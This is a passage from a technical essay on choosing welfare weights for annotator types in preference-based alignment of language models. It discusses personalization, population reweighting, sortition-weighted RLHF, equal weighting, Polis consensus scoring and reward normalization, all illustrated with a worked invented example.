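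Personalization gives B and C far more than the lottery does, and A loses nothing. Gârbacea therefore argues that it is a Pareto improvement, a change in which some people gain and nobody loses. She also cites gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. Personalization needs no welfare weights, because each user's answer depends only on that user's reward function.

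A new user's type is unknown, though, so the model needs a default. One option is the answer with the highest expected reward for an unknown user. This expected reward is the weighted sum W with user shares as the weights, and it is highest for y. The shares are now the probabilities that the user is of each type, rather than each group's share of influence. If the user then says they prefer y to x, the probabilities become 70% for B, 29% for C and 1% for A, and y remains the best choice, with an expected reward of 6.9 against 6.5 for z. If the user also prefers z to y, C's probability rises to 96% and the model should switch to z.

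Personalization also helps only the types that the developer has fitted. If the developer offered models only for A and B, a member of C would do best with B's model, which gives y, worth 2 points to them instead of 10. Halpern and colleagues nevertheless prefer a small ensemble, partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

Gârbacea lists similar dangers, including filter bubbles, models that lock people into their present values, and psychological manipulation. Her remedy is bounded personalization, in which the model adapts to each user within safety limits that are the same for everyone. Someone still has to decide whose views count in setting those limits, and how much. For example, users may disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss methods of suicide, but the same rule has to apply to all of them.

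Personalization also cannot settle cases in which an answer affects people other than the user. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the tenant has a stake in the reply, but only the landlord's preferences shape it. The kidney data are the clearest example, because an algorithm cannot give each citizen the allocation they prefer when only one patient can receive the kidney.

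## Reweighting the types to match the intended users

Even with personalization, some answers have to be the same for everyone, and choosing them requires welfare weights. If every user counts equally, each type's weight is its share of users, but the annotator pool gives only the type's share of annotators. Survey researchers face the same problem when poll respondents differ from the public, and they correct for it by giving underrepresented groups more weight.

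The developer first chooses a target population, then estimates each type's share of it, and finally multiplies each type's weight by

user share / pool share

In the invented example, the factors are 0.45/0.70 = 0.643 for type A, 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for B and 0.20/0.10 = 2 for C.

If the developer has already fitted a reward function for each type, reweighting means replacing the pool shares in W with user shares, and y wins instead of x. Pooled training has no welfare weights to replace, so the developer multiplies the loss on each annotator's labels by the factor for that annotator's type. Answer x then beats y in 50% of the judgements instead of 72%. The Borda count of y rises from 55% to 62% and that of x falls from 72% to 48%, so y wins here too, although pooled training and W won't always favour the same answer.

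Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of correction on simulated labels for offensive tweets. Half of their imagined population was strict about offensive language and half was lenient, but six lenient annotators and only three strict ones labeled each tweet. The factors were 0.75 for lenient annotators and 1.5 for strict ones, so the researchers copied every strict label once to double its weight.

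A classifier trained on the unbalanced labels misjudged what fraction of people would find a tweet offensive, and its error was larger when the two types differed more. Duplicating the strict labels reduced the error to about that of a classifier trained on a balanced pool. Standard accuracy was much the same with and without the correction, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the imbalance. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction clearly helped only on ambiguous tweets. The test also favoured the correction, because the researchers knew both shares exactly and the annotators differed only in type.

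Copying labels also requires whole numbers. Rounding 0.643, 1.75 and 2 would give one copy of A's labels and two of everyone else's, for shares of 54%, 31% and 15%. With those weights, x would win again, by 6.2 to 5.8. Eckman and colleagues allow for scaling the factors up before rounding. A developer can also avoid rounding by putting the factors directly into the loss.

### Estimating the user shares

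No census counts annotator types, but a developer can divide people into demographic cells, such as age groups, and measure how common each type is among the annotators in each cell. The estimate is then

user share of type k = sum over all cells of (cell's share of users × frequency of type k in that cell)

Two age groups are enough to produce the shares in the invented example:

| Age | Annotators | Share of users | Type A | Type B | Type C |
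|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 800 | 30% | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| 35 and over | 200 | 70% | 30% | 44% | 26% |

Type C's user share is 0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 26% = 20%. The same calculation gives 45% for A and 35% for B. In the pool, where four fifths of the annotators are under 35, the shares are 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C.

The cells have to divide people by traits that matter for the task. Eckman and colleagues recommend finding the traits that influence both who becomes an annotator and how they label, then getting population figures from a census or a good survey. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity significantly affected judgements about fair content moderation. Population figures for political views usually have to come from surveys. The cells also shrink quickly as traits are added. Four traits with three categories each make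 81 cells, or an average of about 12 people per cell in a pool of 1,000.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because the result depends more on a few people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this loss in 1965. In the form given in CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of

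1 + (variance of the weights) / (average weight)²

With 700 annotators weighted at 0.643, 200 at 1.75 and 100 at 2, the factor is 1.302. Dividing 1,000 by it gives an effective sample size of about 768 equally weighted annotators. The margins of error are 14% wider than with equal weights.

The loss in effective sample size grows quickly as a type becomes rarer in the pool. If C made up 1% of the annotators and A 79%, each of the ten members of C would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to 205. Developers can cap the largest weights to limit the loss, but then C stays underrepresented.

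*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, warns that Kish's formula can misstate the precision lost to weighting when the weights are related to what is being estimated. They are related here. If all members of a type had identical reward functions, and the developer knew those functions and the user shares exactly, reweighting would not make the comparison of x and y any less certain. The figure of 768 applies to quantities unrelated to type, such as how often annotators click the wrong button.

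In practice, the developer has to estimate the user shares too, and in the age example they depend mostly on 200 older annotators. Each older annotator represents 3.5 times as many users as an average annotator, and each younger one represents 0.375 times as many. By Kish's formula, these weights give an effective sample size of only 390. A thousand randomly drawn users would rank y above x about 99% of the time, compared with about 94% for this pool. Doubling the number of older annotators would raise the pool's figure to 98.5%, but doubling the number of younger ones would hardly change it.

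### Sortition-weighted RLHF

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reweight people by demographics without fitting types. Sortition is the random selection of people for a citizens' assembly, with quotas so that it resembles the public. Sana and colleagues apply it to the participants in PRISM, the study that linked chatbot ratings to detailed profiles of the raters, with American adults as the target population.

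Their quotas cover ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A category with 20% of the population, for example, must fill between 18% and 22% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. An algorithm assigns a probability to each possible panel of this size so that the rater least likely to be selected has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely rater, and so on.

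The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. If L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons and k is the size of the panel, the total loss is

L_hard = (1/k) × (sum of L_i over the panel)

The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by π_i, their chance of selection:

L_soft = (1/k) × (sum of π_i L_i over all raters)

Both formulas first average over each rater's own comparisons, so raters with more comparisons don't get extra weight. Rater i is on the panel in a fraction π_i of draws, so the Hard Panel loss averaged over all possible draws equals the Soft Panel loss.

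The selection chances reweight the types in the same way as the ratio of user share to pool share. In the age example, a panel of 100 would need 30 of the 800 younger annotators and 70 of the 200 older ones. Their chances of selection would be 3.75% and 35%, in the same proportion as the factors 0.375 and 3.5.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They compared both methods with unweighted training on all raters and with training on PRISM's census-matched American sample. They evaluated the models on 75 principles for AI behaviour from an earlier study, in which about 1,000 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers to every question five times. An answer scores four points for first place and none for last, so an average model scores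 two.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score, 1B model | Score, 3B model | Score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

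In direct comparisons between the largest models, the Hard Panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 61.8% of the time. The Soft Panel's answers beat the unweighted model's 52.0% of the time, with a confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%.

The Soft Panel result is the cleaner evidence for reweighting, because both models in that comparison learned from the same data. But the improvement is small, and some of it may come from counting each rater once, which the unweighted model does not do.

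Representativeness is a less plausible explanation for the Hard Panel's much larger lead, since the Soft Panel has the same demographic target. Repetition may also have caused the lead. Every model received 3,538 updates, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about twenty times and the unweighted model only twice. At every model size, the two smallest datasets produced the two best models. Sana and colleagues retrained those two with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about as much as the unweighted model's, and the order stayed the same. Even then, the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about twelve times. Training another model on data from 145 raters drawn without quotas would have helped to separate the two explanations.

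The result also comes from a single panel, and the confidence intervals reflect variation in the judge's rankings, not in who was selected for the panel. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, yet it beat the all-American sample on principles that Americans had written, which is odd if the lead came from representing Americans better. And because the quotas apply to one trait at a time, a panel could have the right numbers of women and of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

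A later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel remains the best method on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel discards much better data.

### Where reweighting fails

The estimate by cells assumes that annotators of a given age resemble users of that age, which may not be true of people who do paid tasks online. In the example, 30% of the older annotators belong to type A and 44% to B. If the true figures for older users were 35% and 39%, x would beat y by 5.68 to 5.66. If instead 20% of older users belonged to A and 36% to C, y and z would tie. In both cases the age distribution would still match that of the users exactly, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

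Eckman and colleagues add that annotators sometimes misreport their traits. The developer could avoid cells by asking a random sample of users to judge a few pairs, then using the mixture model to assign those users to types. About 400 users would give roughly the same precision as the 1,000 annotators in the age example. Some users would refuse, though, and those who agreed might differ from the rest.

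Reweighting can't help a type that is missing from the pool, because that type has no labels to multiply. If the pool had no members of C, the developer would give A 56% of the weight and B 44%. Answer y would still win, but z, C's favourite, would drop from 5.1 points to 3.9. On questions where C's strong preferences should decide the outcome, the developer would get the wrong answer with no sign of the error.

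Even a type that is merely scarce can change the result if it has a lot at stake. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which 90% of people prefer the second of two answers by half a point, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5 points. The first answer has the higher average reward, but the second would come out ahead if the offended group made up less than about 4.5% of the pool and the developer weighted types by pool share.

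Reweighting also requires the pool shares, which binary comparisons may not reveal. As shown earlier, a pool divided equally between exact opposites looks the same as a pool with no preferences, and the shares can be just as uncertain when one side is larger. For example, annotators might compare a casual, a neutral and a formal answer, where each step up in formality adds three points for people who like formality and subtracts three for people who dislike it. In one pool, 60% of people like formality and 40% dislike it. In another, 20% like it and 80% don't care. In both pools, formal beats casual 60% of the time, and the more formal answer wins 59% of the time in the other two pairs. If each person judges only one pair, the developer can't tell whether people who dislike formality make up 40% of the pool or none of it.

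*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity between lasting differences among people and the lack of a clear preference, which a forced choice hides. Offering a "no preference" button or showing all three answers at once would help distinguish the two pools. With all three shown, the neutral answer would get 5% of the choices in the first pool and 28% in the second, because people who care about formality rarely choose it.

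Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three answers can determine the whole distribution of preferences, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem requires unlimited users, rewards that are linear in known features, and enough variety in the answers. The answers people see must also be unrelated to their type. This condition would fail if a developer sent medical prompts mainly to doctors and doctors had distinctive tastes.

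Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can recover an individual's linear reward function, but the number of varied comparisons has to grow with the number of features. With a thousand features, each person would have to judge at least a thousand pairs, each of them many times, because a single judgement isn't enough to estimate a probability. If there are only a few types, a mixture model needs fewer comparisons from each person, since all the members of a type help to estimate the same function.

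### Who the intended users are

All these calculations depend on a target population, which the developer has to choose. Present users are the easiest to study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Most use was personal in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. A developer who assumed the typical user was an office worker would have the wrong target in all four. People willing to donate their conversations may not be typical users, so these figures are an uncertain basis for user shares.

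User shares estimated at launch can also go out of date as use changes. Over the study's three years, conversations in which people combined a request with something personal grew to a fifth or more of the total. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of reward models whose weights the developer can refit as the population changes. In preliminary tests on PRISM data with simulated annotators from earlier periods, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome, especially when the jurors disagreed.

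Earlier weighting also partly determines who the present users are. Suppose a developer launches a model trained with pool shares as weights, and half the users of types B and C leave because it gives x. Type A then makes up 62% of those who remain, B 24% and C 14%. If the developer now changes the weights to match present users, x wins by 6.8 to 5.6, and the people who left no longer count. Weighting for hoped-for users would avoid this, but it requires a forecast, and a developer could choose a forecast that gives the result it already prefers.

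A third possibility is to include people who never use the model but are affected by it. If an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applications, the applicants have more at stake than the employer's staff. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the ideal of considering the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect.

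Since no developer can ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to choose a smaller group. A developer could select a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let the affected people elect representatives. People could also delegate their say to someone they trust, who could pass it on in turn. Small children and animals might need representatives of their own. With elections or delegation, people's votes determine the weights, so nobody has to estimate each type's share of the population.

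Conitzer and colleagues expect broader input to make the system fairer, reduce the risk of missing something important and win wider acceptance. Not all of these benefits require weights proportional to population. One person in the pool noticing a problem may be enough to avoid missing it. Fairness is a stronger reason to care about shares, but it doesn't settle whether someone the system affects once a year should count as much as someone who relies on it every day.

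*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for language models, already argued that labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect, particularly on tasks where people may disagree. Its labellers had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American.

### Counting people or messages

A developer who has chosen to weight by present users must still decide whether to count people or their use of the model. If members of C each send four times as many messages as other users, the three types' shares of messages are 28%, 22% and 50%. With these weights, z wins with 6.9 points, against 4.4 for y and 3.8 for x. z overtakes y once C's members each send about 1.44 times as many messages as other users.

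Differences of this size are realistic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 people in a four-week experiment spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Heavy use changes the weights only if it is more common in some types than in others, which these figures don't show.

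The difference may be greater for some kinds of conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) examined about 6,000 heavy users and found that a small number of them accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use. If user share were measured by messages, this group would strongly influence how warm or intimate the model is with everyone.

The argument for weighting by messages is that people benefit from a model one answer at a time. If a point of reward is worth the same in every answer, weighting by messages gives the highest total reward across all the answers people receive. A person who sends forty messages a day could also get forty answers a day in a style they dislike.

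But someone's fortieth message may matter less to them than their first, and a person who asks a single question about a medical emergency may have more at stake than someone who chats all day. Heavy use can also be a symptom of dependence, in which case counting messages would train the model further towards the tastes of the people it may be harming. Users could also increase their own weight by sending more messages, and automated accounts could do this easily. Counting people instead of messages removes the incentive to send more, but still requires a way to detect duplicate and automated accounts.

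A cap on messages per person falls between the two, but the winner can depend on the cap. If typical users send ten messages a day and members of C send forty, a daily cap of twelve gives C a weight of 23% and y wins, while a cap of fifteen gives C 27% and z wins.

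## Equal weight for every type

To weight by user share, a developer has to choose a target population, estimate each type's share of it, and decide whether to count people or messages. Equal weighting skips all of this. If there are K types, each gets

w_k = 1/K

whatever its size. In the invented example, this makes z the winner.

Weighting every type equally gives each member of a small type more weight than each member of a large one. If there are K types and a type makes up a share s of the population, each of its members counts 1/(K × s) times as much as they would under weighting by population share.

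| Type | Share of annotators | Weight per annotator | Share of users | Weight per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.48 | 45% | 0.74 |
| B | 20% | 1.67 | 35% | 0.95 |
| C | 10% | 3.33 | 20% | 1.67 |

A type C annotator counts seven times as much as a type A annotator, and a type C user counts 2.25 times as much as a type A user. Switching from x to z cuts the average annotator's reward from 7.5 points to 4.1. Switching from y to z cuts the average user's reward by only 0.7 points.

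### Reasons to ignore size

The most practical reason for equal weighting is that the developer may not know the user shares. Because W is a weighted sum, the developer needs only their expected values. If the developer has no reason to think any type is more common than another, each type's expected share is 1/K, and equal weighting gives the highest expected reward per user. Developers usually know more than that, though. For example, a pool that is 70% type A is biased evidence about the users, but it still suggests that A is not the rarest type.

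Sometimes the pool shares are clearly arbitrary. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained a model on survey data from five countries. The data had 712 items from Japan and only 309 from China, which has more than ten times Japan's population. Weighting by share of the data would give Japan 28% and China 12%. Equal weights of 20% come closer to the population shares for all five countries, though they don't match them.

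Another argument treats each type as a viewpoint. An objection to an answer is no less sound because few people raise it, so a developer who wants to hear every kind of objection has little reason to weight types by their size. This is a good argument for including every type in the pool, but a weaker one for equal welfare weights. W adds up how much people like the answers, and deserving to be heard doesn't obviously entitle a type to a third of the total weight.

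Equal weighting also protects minorities. If two types are weighted by share, a 10% minority needs more than nine times the majority's stake to win. With equal weights, it only needs a larger stake than the majority's, however few members it has. This protection weakens as the number of types grows. If one type disagrees with nine others, it again needs more than nine times their average stake.

Ding and colleagues prove a related result about dividing a budget of human labels among groups, with AI-generated labels covering the rest. Suppose each group's preferences must be represented with some minimum accuracy, and the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. Maximizing average accuracy per person can still leave one group far below its minimum, but some set of group weights always allows an allocation that meets them all. The right weights depend on the groups' needs, so the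 theorem supports departing from equal weight per person but doesn't specifically support giving each group a weight of 1/K.

Small groups don't always deserve this much protection. If 10 of 1,000 annotators conspired to favour one company's products and the mixture model classified them as a third type, they would get a third of the total weight, and each would count 33 times as much as an average annotator. They could gain more weight by posing as two different types, but not by recruiting more conspirators.

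### Equal weighting in practice

Some federated training systems weight every group equally. In federated training, groups keep their preference data private. A central server sends the model's answers to each group, whose own small preference model returns a reward. The server then combines the rewards to train one shared model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in a set of Pew opinion surveys as one group. Its average rule adds the countries' rewards and divides by the number of countries, so a country's population doesn't affect its weight.

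Srewa and colleagues compared equal weighting with several other rules, including an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. In one test, the model had to rank survey answers as people in each country would. When training used a Borda-style score, the worst-served country scored 0.47 with equal weights and 0.45 with the adaptive rule. The average across countries was 0.58 with equal weights and 0.61 with the adaptive rule. These differences are too small to favour either rule, and Srewa and colleagues caution that the surveys may contain relatively little conflict between countries.

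Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) later argued in *APPA* that equal averaging systematically underserves the worst-served groups and builds majority bias into the model. Every group has the same weight, so the majority must be one of groups, not of people. If eight of ten countries hold similar opinions, they have 80% of the weight even if most people live in the other two.

Developers can also equalize the groups' weights in the training loss. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by dividing the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons from its group, so that every group had the same total weight. In simulations with two groups, the correction helped when the groups differed only in size. It was not enough when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, and it had no effect when the groups were the same size.

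Their model receives a description of the group with each prompt, so it can give different groups different answers. The weights therefore affect how well it learns each group's preferences, not whose preferences determine the answer. When everyone has to get the same answer, dividing by group size gives each type an equal label share, which isn't the same as an equal welfare weight. In the earlier invented example, pooled training with equal label shares picks y, whereas weighting the rewards equally picks z.

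Polis, an online platform for public consultations, also disregards group size. Participants write short comments and vote on other people's, and Taiwan has used the results in deciding how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that the software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, much as a mixture model sorts annotators by their judgements. It then looks for comments that all the groups support. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page of the platform's documentation, the software estimates the agreement rate in each group as

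P = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of votes)

and multiplies the rates together:

score = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_K

The logarithm of this score is the sum of the logarithms of the rates, each with the same weight. Because of the logarithms, a low rate in any one group lowers the score sharply. Suppose three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the participants. One comment has 90%, 90% and 40% support in these groups, and another has 70% in every group. The first has more support overall (87.5%) and a higher average across the groups. But the product of its rates is 0.324, compared with 0.343 for the second, so Polis ranks the second comment higher.

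The Computational Democracy Project presents the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, because even one small group can block a comment if its members are united. The added 1 and 2 in the formula weaken this veto when a group has cast few votes. If all the voters in a group reject a comment, the group's estimated agreement rate is 1/6 with four voters and 1/402 with 400.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that multiplying groups' approval rates without accounting for group size can favor uneven support. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a comment, and the two groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group approves, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the product is 0.43. Blair and colleagues also consider raising each group's rate to the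 power of its population share before multiplying. This gives 0.60 for the even split and 0.55 for the uneven one, reversing the order.

### Splitting a type changes the winner

The most serious objection to equal weighting is that the result depends on how finely the mixture model divides people. Suppose it splits A into two types with identical reward functions. There are now four types, each with a weight of 1/4, and A's rewards enter the sum twice:

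- x scores (10 + 10 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5.75.
- y scores (5 + 5 + 9 + 2)/4 = 5.25.
- z scores (3 + 3 + 5 + 10)/4 = 5.25.

Answer x replaces z, although nobody has changed their mind, joined or left. The seemingly technical choice of K is therefore also a choice of welfare weights.

The same thing can happen in Polis. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second support one comment, and 60% and 80% support another, the second comment wins by 0.48 to 0.45. If the software splits the first group into two identical halves, the first comment wins by 0.41 to 0.29.

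Developers generally choose K for reasons unrelated to fairness. One method is to fit the mixture model with several values of K and keep the value that best predicts held-out judgements. Park and colleagues note that fitting more types distorts individual preferences less but leaves less data for learning each type's reward function. Polis tries two to five groups and calculates a silhouette coefficient for each number, which is high when people resemble their own group much more than other groups. To keep the display from changing constantly, it adopts a new number only after that number has scored best four times in a row.

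These criteria tend to split large types more than small ones, because more data reveal finer distinctions. With 700 annotators of type A and only 100 of type C, a model is more likely to detect subtypes within A. In an extreme case, a developer might split the types until each had 100 annotators, giving seven types within A, two within B and one C. Equal weights would then add up to 70%, 20% and 10%, the original pool shares. Equal weighting therefore differs from weighting by pool share only if the types remain unequal in size.

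The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect groups. The choice of method can matter a great deal. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to 2,836 voters who had marked every candidate they approved of in the 2007 French presidential election. Of these voters, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, who drew support from across the political spectrum, but the method ranked him 11th of 12 because of how it had clustered the voters. When Blair and colleagues hid more than half the votes at random, the method's rankings became noticeably less reliable. Real Polis data are usually sparser still. In a conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, participants had voted on an average of only 15.7% of the comments.

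### Can merging solve the problem?

The developer can address this by merging types with the same preferences, but this requires a threshold for how close their rewards must be, because two estimated reward functions are never exactly alike. Suppose one half of A has the original rewards of 10, 5 and 3, and the model estimates 9.5, 5.5 and 3 for the other half. If the developer merges types whose rewards differ by up to one point, z wins by 6.0 to 5.4. If the threshold is a quarter of a point, the halves remain separate and x wins with 5.6. A small change in the threshold or the estimates can therefore shift a lot of weight.

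A smoother remedy is to let similar types share weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, a 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, sets out axioms for weights that stay stable when someone adds near-duplicates. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) explains that if a set of perfect clones keeps the same total weight, each clone's weight must fall as more are added. Under such a rule, the two identical halves of A would each get a sixth of the weight, and z would win again.

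This handles exact copies well, but the developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between types. Two types that agree on everything except religion would look almost identical if few of the test prompts concerned religion, and quite different if many did. The developer no longer chooses K directly, but the choice of prompts and distance measure now affects the weights.

A developer can also use groups defined by someone else, as federated systems do with countries. The developer then cannot change the weights by adjusting K, but national borders are no better suited to the purpose. In a survey of every country, the European Union's 27 members would together have 27 times India's weight, although India has about three times as many people.

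Blair and colleagues instead use many divisions. Each comment divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score a comment, they measure how well it appeals to both sides of each division made by the other comments, and average the results. This is much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method, but the duplication problem reappears among comments. If participants submit the same comment five times, the average counts that division five times. Blair and colleagues suggest giving platitudes and irrelevant comments less weight, which again requires someone's judgement. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead seeks a minimum level of welfare for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap.

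### Equal weights on unequal scales

Even with the right number of types, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a type with larger differences between its rewards has more effect on the sum. Bradley–Terry produces larger differences for types whose members answer more consistently. If annotators judge answers with twice as much random error, the fitted differences are half as large, even if the underlying preferences are the same.

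Suppose C's annotators work in a hurry and the model fits rewards of 0.5, 1 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 10. With equal weights, y now wins with 5.0 points, and z falls to 4.3. The halved rewards mean that C's annotators choose z over y 98.2% of the time instead of 99.97%, so fewer than two careless answers in a hundred are enough to change the winner.

Disagreement within a type has the same effect as carelessness. If 80% of a type's members always choose one answer and 20% always choose the other, the fitted difference is only 1.4 points, even though every member is certain. A type whose members disagree will therefore have less influence than a uniform type with the same nominal weight.

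To correct for this, a developer can normalize each type's rewards before adding them up. One method uses the range, so that each type's worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1. Another subtracts the type's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that every type's rewards have a variance of 1. In the invented example, the two methods select different answers:

| Rewards, equally weighted | x | y | z |
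|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.33 | 5.33 | **6.00** |
| Normalized by range | 0.333 | 0.466 | **0.476** |
| Normalized by variance | −0.21 | **0.12** | 0.09 |

Normalizing by range assumes that the difference between the best and worst answers matters equally to every type. Normalizing by variance assumes the same about the typical difference between answers. Both are assumptions about how to compare people's welfare, and annotators' choices can't confirm either.

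The range also depends on extreme answers. Suppose the model generates a fourth answer, which gets 3 points from A, 2 from B and −8 from C. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles C's range and so halves C's preference for z over y. Answer y then wins by 0.61 to 0.48. The variance is less sensitive to a single bad answer when there are many candidates, but it also depends on which answers the developer includes.

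Any normalization can also erase real differences in what people have at stake. In the earlier example, screen-reader users lost six points from a table and everyone else gained half a point. If the developer normalized the rewards for this pair alone, both groups would have a stake of one, and two equally weighted types would tie. Normalizing across many prompts at once is better, because screen-reader users could then keep a strong preference about tables and a weak one about tone, and only their overall stake would match that of other users.

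Park and colleagues assume in their theory that everyone's rewards lie within the same limits. They also propose a different kind of feedback, in which each person divides 100% among the possible answers. Because everyone has the same total, no one can gain influence by using larger numbers, but the feedback also doesn't show how much the whole question matters to each person.

Groups can have unequal influence even when their rewards share a common range. Srewa and colleagues put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their measures is the cosine similarity between the shared model's distribution of survey answers and the distribution predicted by a country's own preference model. If the country's model predicts that everyone will choose the same one of four options, the reward can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If it predicts an equal split among the four, the reward can't fall below 0.5.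 The divided country therefore has only half as much range with which to influence the average.

### The cost in noise

Equal weighting makes the result depend heavily on the types with the least data. Suppose A, B and C supply 700, 200 and 100 labels, and every label is equally noisy. The variance of a type's average is proportional to 1 divided by its number of labels, and the variance of the weighted sum is proportional to

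w_A²/700 + w_B²/200 + w_C²/100

With pool shares as weights, this is 0.00100. With equal weights, it is 0.00183, about 1.8 times as much. The 1,000 labels are then only as informative as 548 labels that each count the same, and the margins of error are 35% wider. If C had supplied 10 labels and A 790, equal weights for the types would raise the variance almost twelvefold.

The remedy is to collect more labels from small types. A hundred extra labels from C would reduce the variance under equal weighting by 30%, compared with about 1% for a hundred from A. But the developer needs to identify C's members first, perhaps with a short set of test comparisons.

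The assumption of equal noise per label is also optimistic for a type with strong preferences. Under equal weights, z beats y only if C prefers it by more than six points, since A and B together prefer y by that much. If C prefers z by eight points, 100 labels on this pair will almost certainly all favour z. But they would also be unanimous 78% of the time if the preference were exactly six points, and 16% if it were four. The winner therefore depends on the size of C's preference, which these labels can hardly measure.

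### Between equal and proportional weights

A developer who finds share weights too harsh on minorities and equal weights too generous can choose something in between:

w_k proportional to (share of type k)^a

Setting a to 1 gives share weights and setting it to 0 gives equal weights. At a = ½, the weights are proportional to the square roots of the shares. For pool shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the square roots are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, and dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Answer x still wins, with 6.0 points against 5.5 for y and 4.9 for z. An annotator of type C counts 2.6 times as much as one of type A, instead of seven times as much under equal weights.

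The variance is also much lower than with equal weights, only 1.17 times that of share weighting. But the formula doesn't determine which exponent to use. In the example, z wins if a is below about 0.25, y wins between 0.25 and 0.35, and x wins above that. A developer could easily justify any of the three answers as a reasonable compromise.

Splitting is also still a problem, although a smaller one. If the mixture model divides A into two identical halves, square-root weighting raises their combined weight from 52% to 61%. In general, splitting a type into m equal parts multiplies its total weight, before rescaling, by m^(1−a). The result is independent of how the model divides people only when a = 1.

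A well-known rule from voting theory may seem to justify the square root over other exponents. In 1946, Lionel Penrose considered an assembly in which each country has one delegate, who casts a single block vote following the majority at home. If every citizen is independently as likely to vote yes as no, the chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result is about 8% in a country of 100 people and 0.8% in a country of 10,000. The larger country has 100 times as many people, but its delegate needs only ten times the voting power to give every citizen in both countries the same influence over the assembly, because each of its citizens is a tenth as likely to be decisive.

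Neither of Penrose's assumptions fits annotator types. The mixture model groups annotators with similar preferences, so members of a type don't vote independently. A type also doesn't cast a block vote, because its reward function enters the sum with the strength of its preferences included. Penrose also wanted every citizen to have equal influence. In a weighted sum, that requires weights proportional to share, but square-root weights would give members of small types more influence.

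The law doesn't fit the federated systems either, even though their groups are countries whose people disagree. In Srewa and colleagues' first paper, the reward a country returns depends on how its preference model predicts that people will divide among the answers. A country split 51/49 therefore doesn't give its whole weight to the majority's choice, whereas one of Penrose's delegates would.

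## Protecting the worst-served type whatever its size

The max-min rule selects the model with the highest reward for its worst-served type. Like equal weighting, it doesn't depend on how many people belong to each type, but it doesn't fix the weights before training. In the invented example, the lowest reward is 1 for x, 2 for y and 3 for z, so z wins. Splitting type A into identical halves changed the winner under equal weighting, but it makes no difference here because the lowest rewards stay the same.

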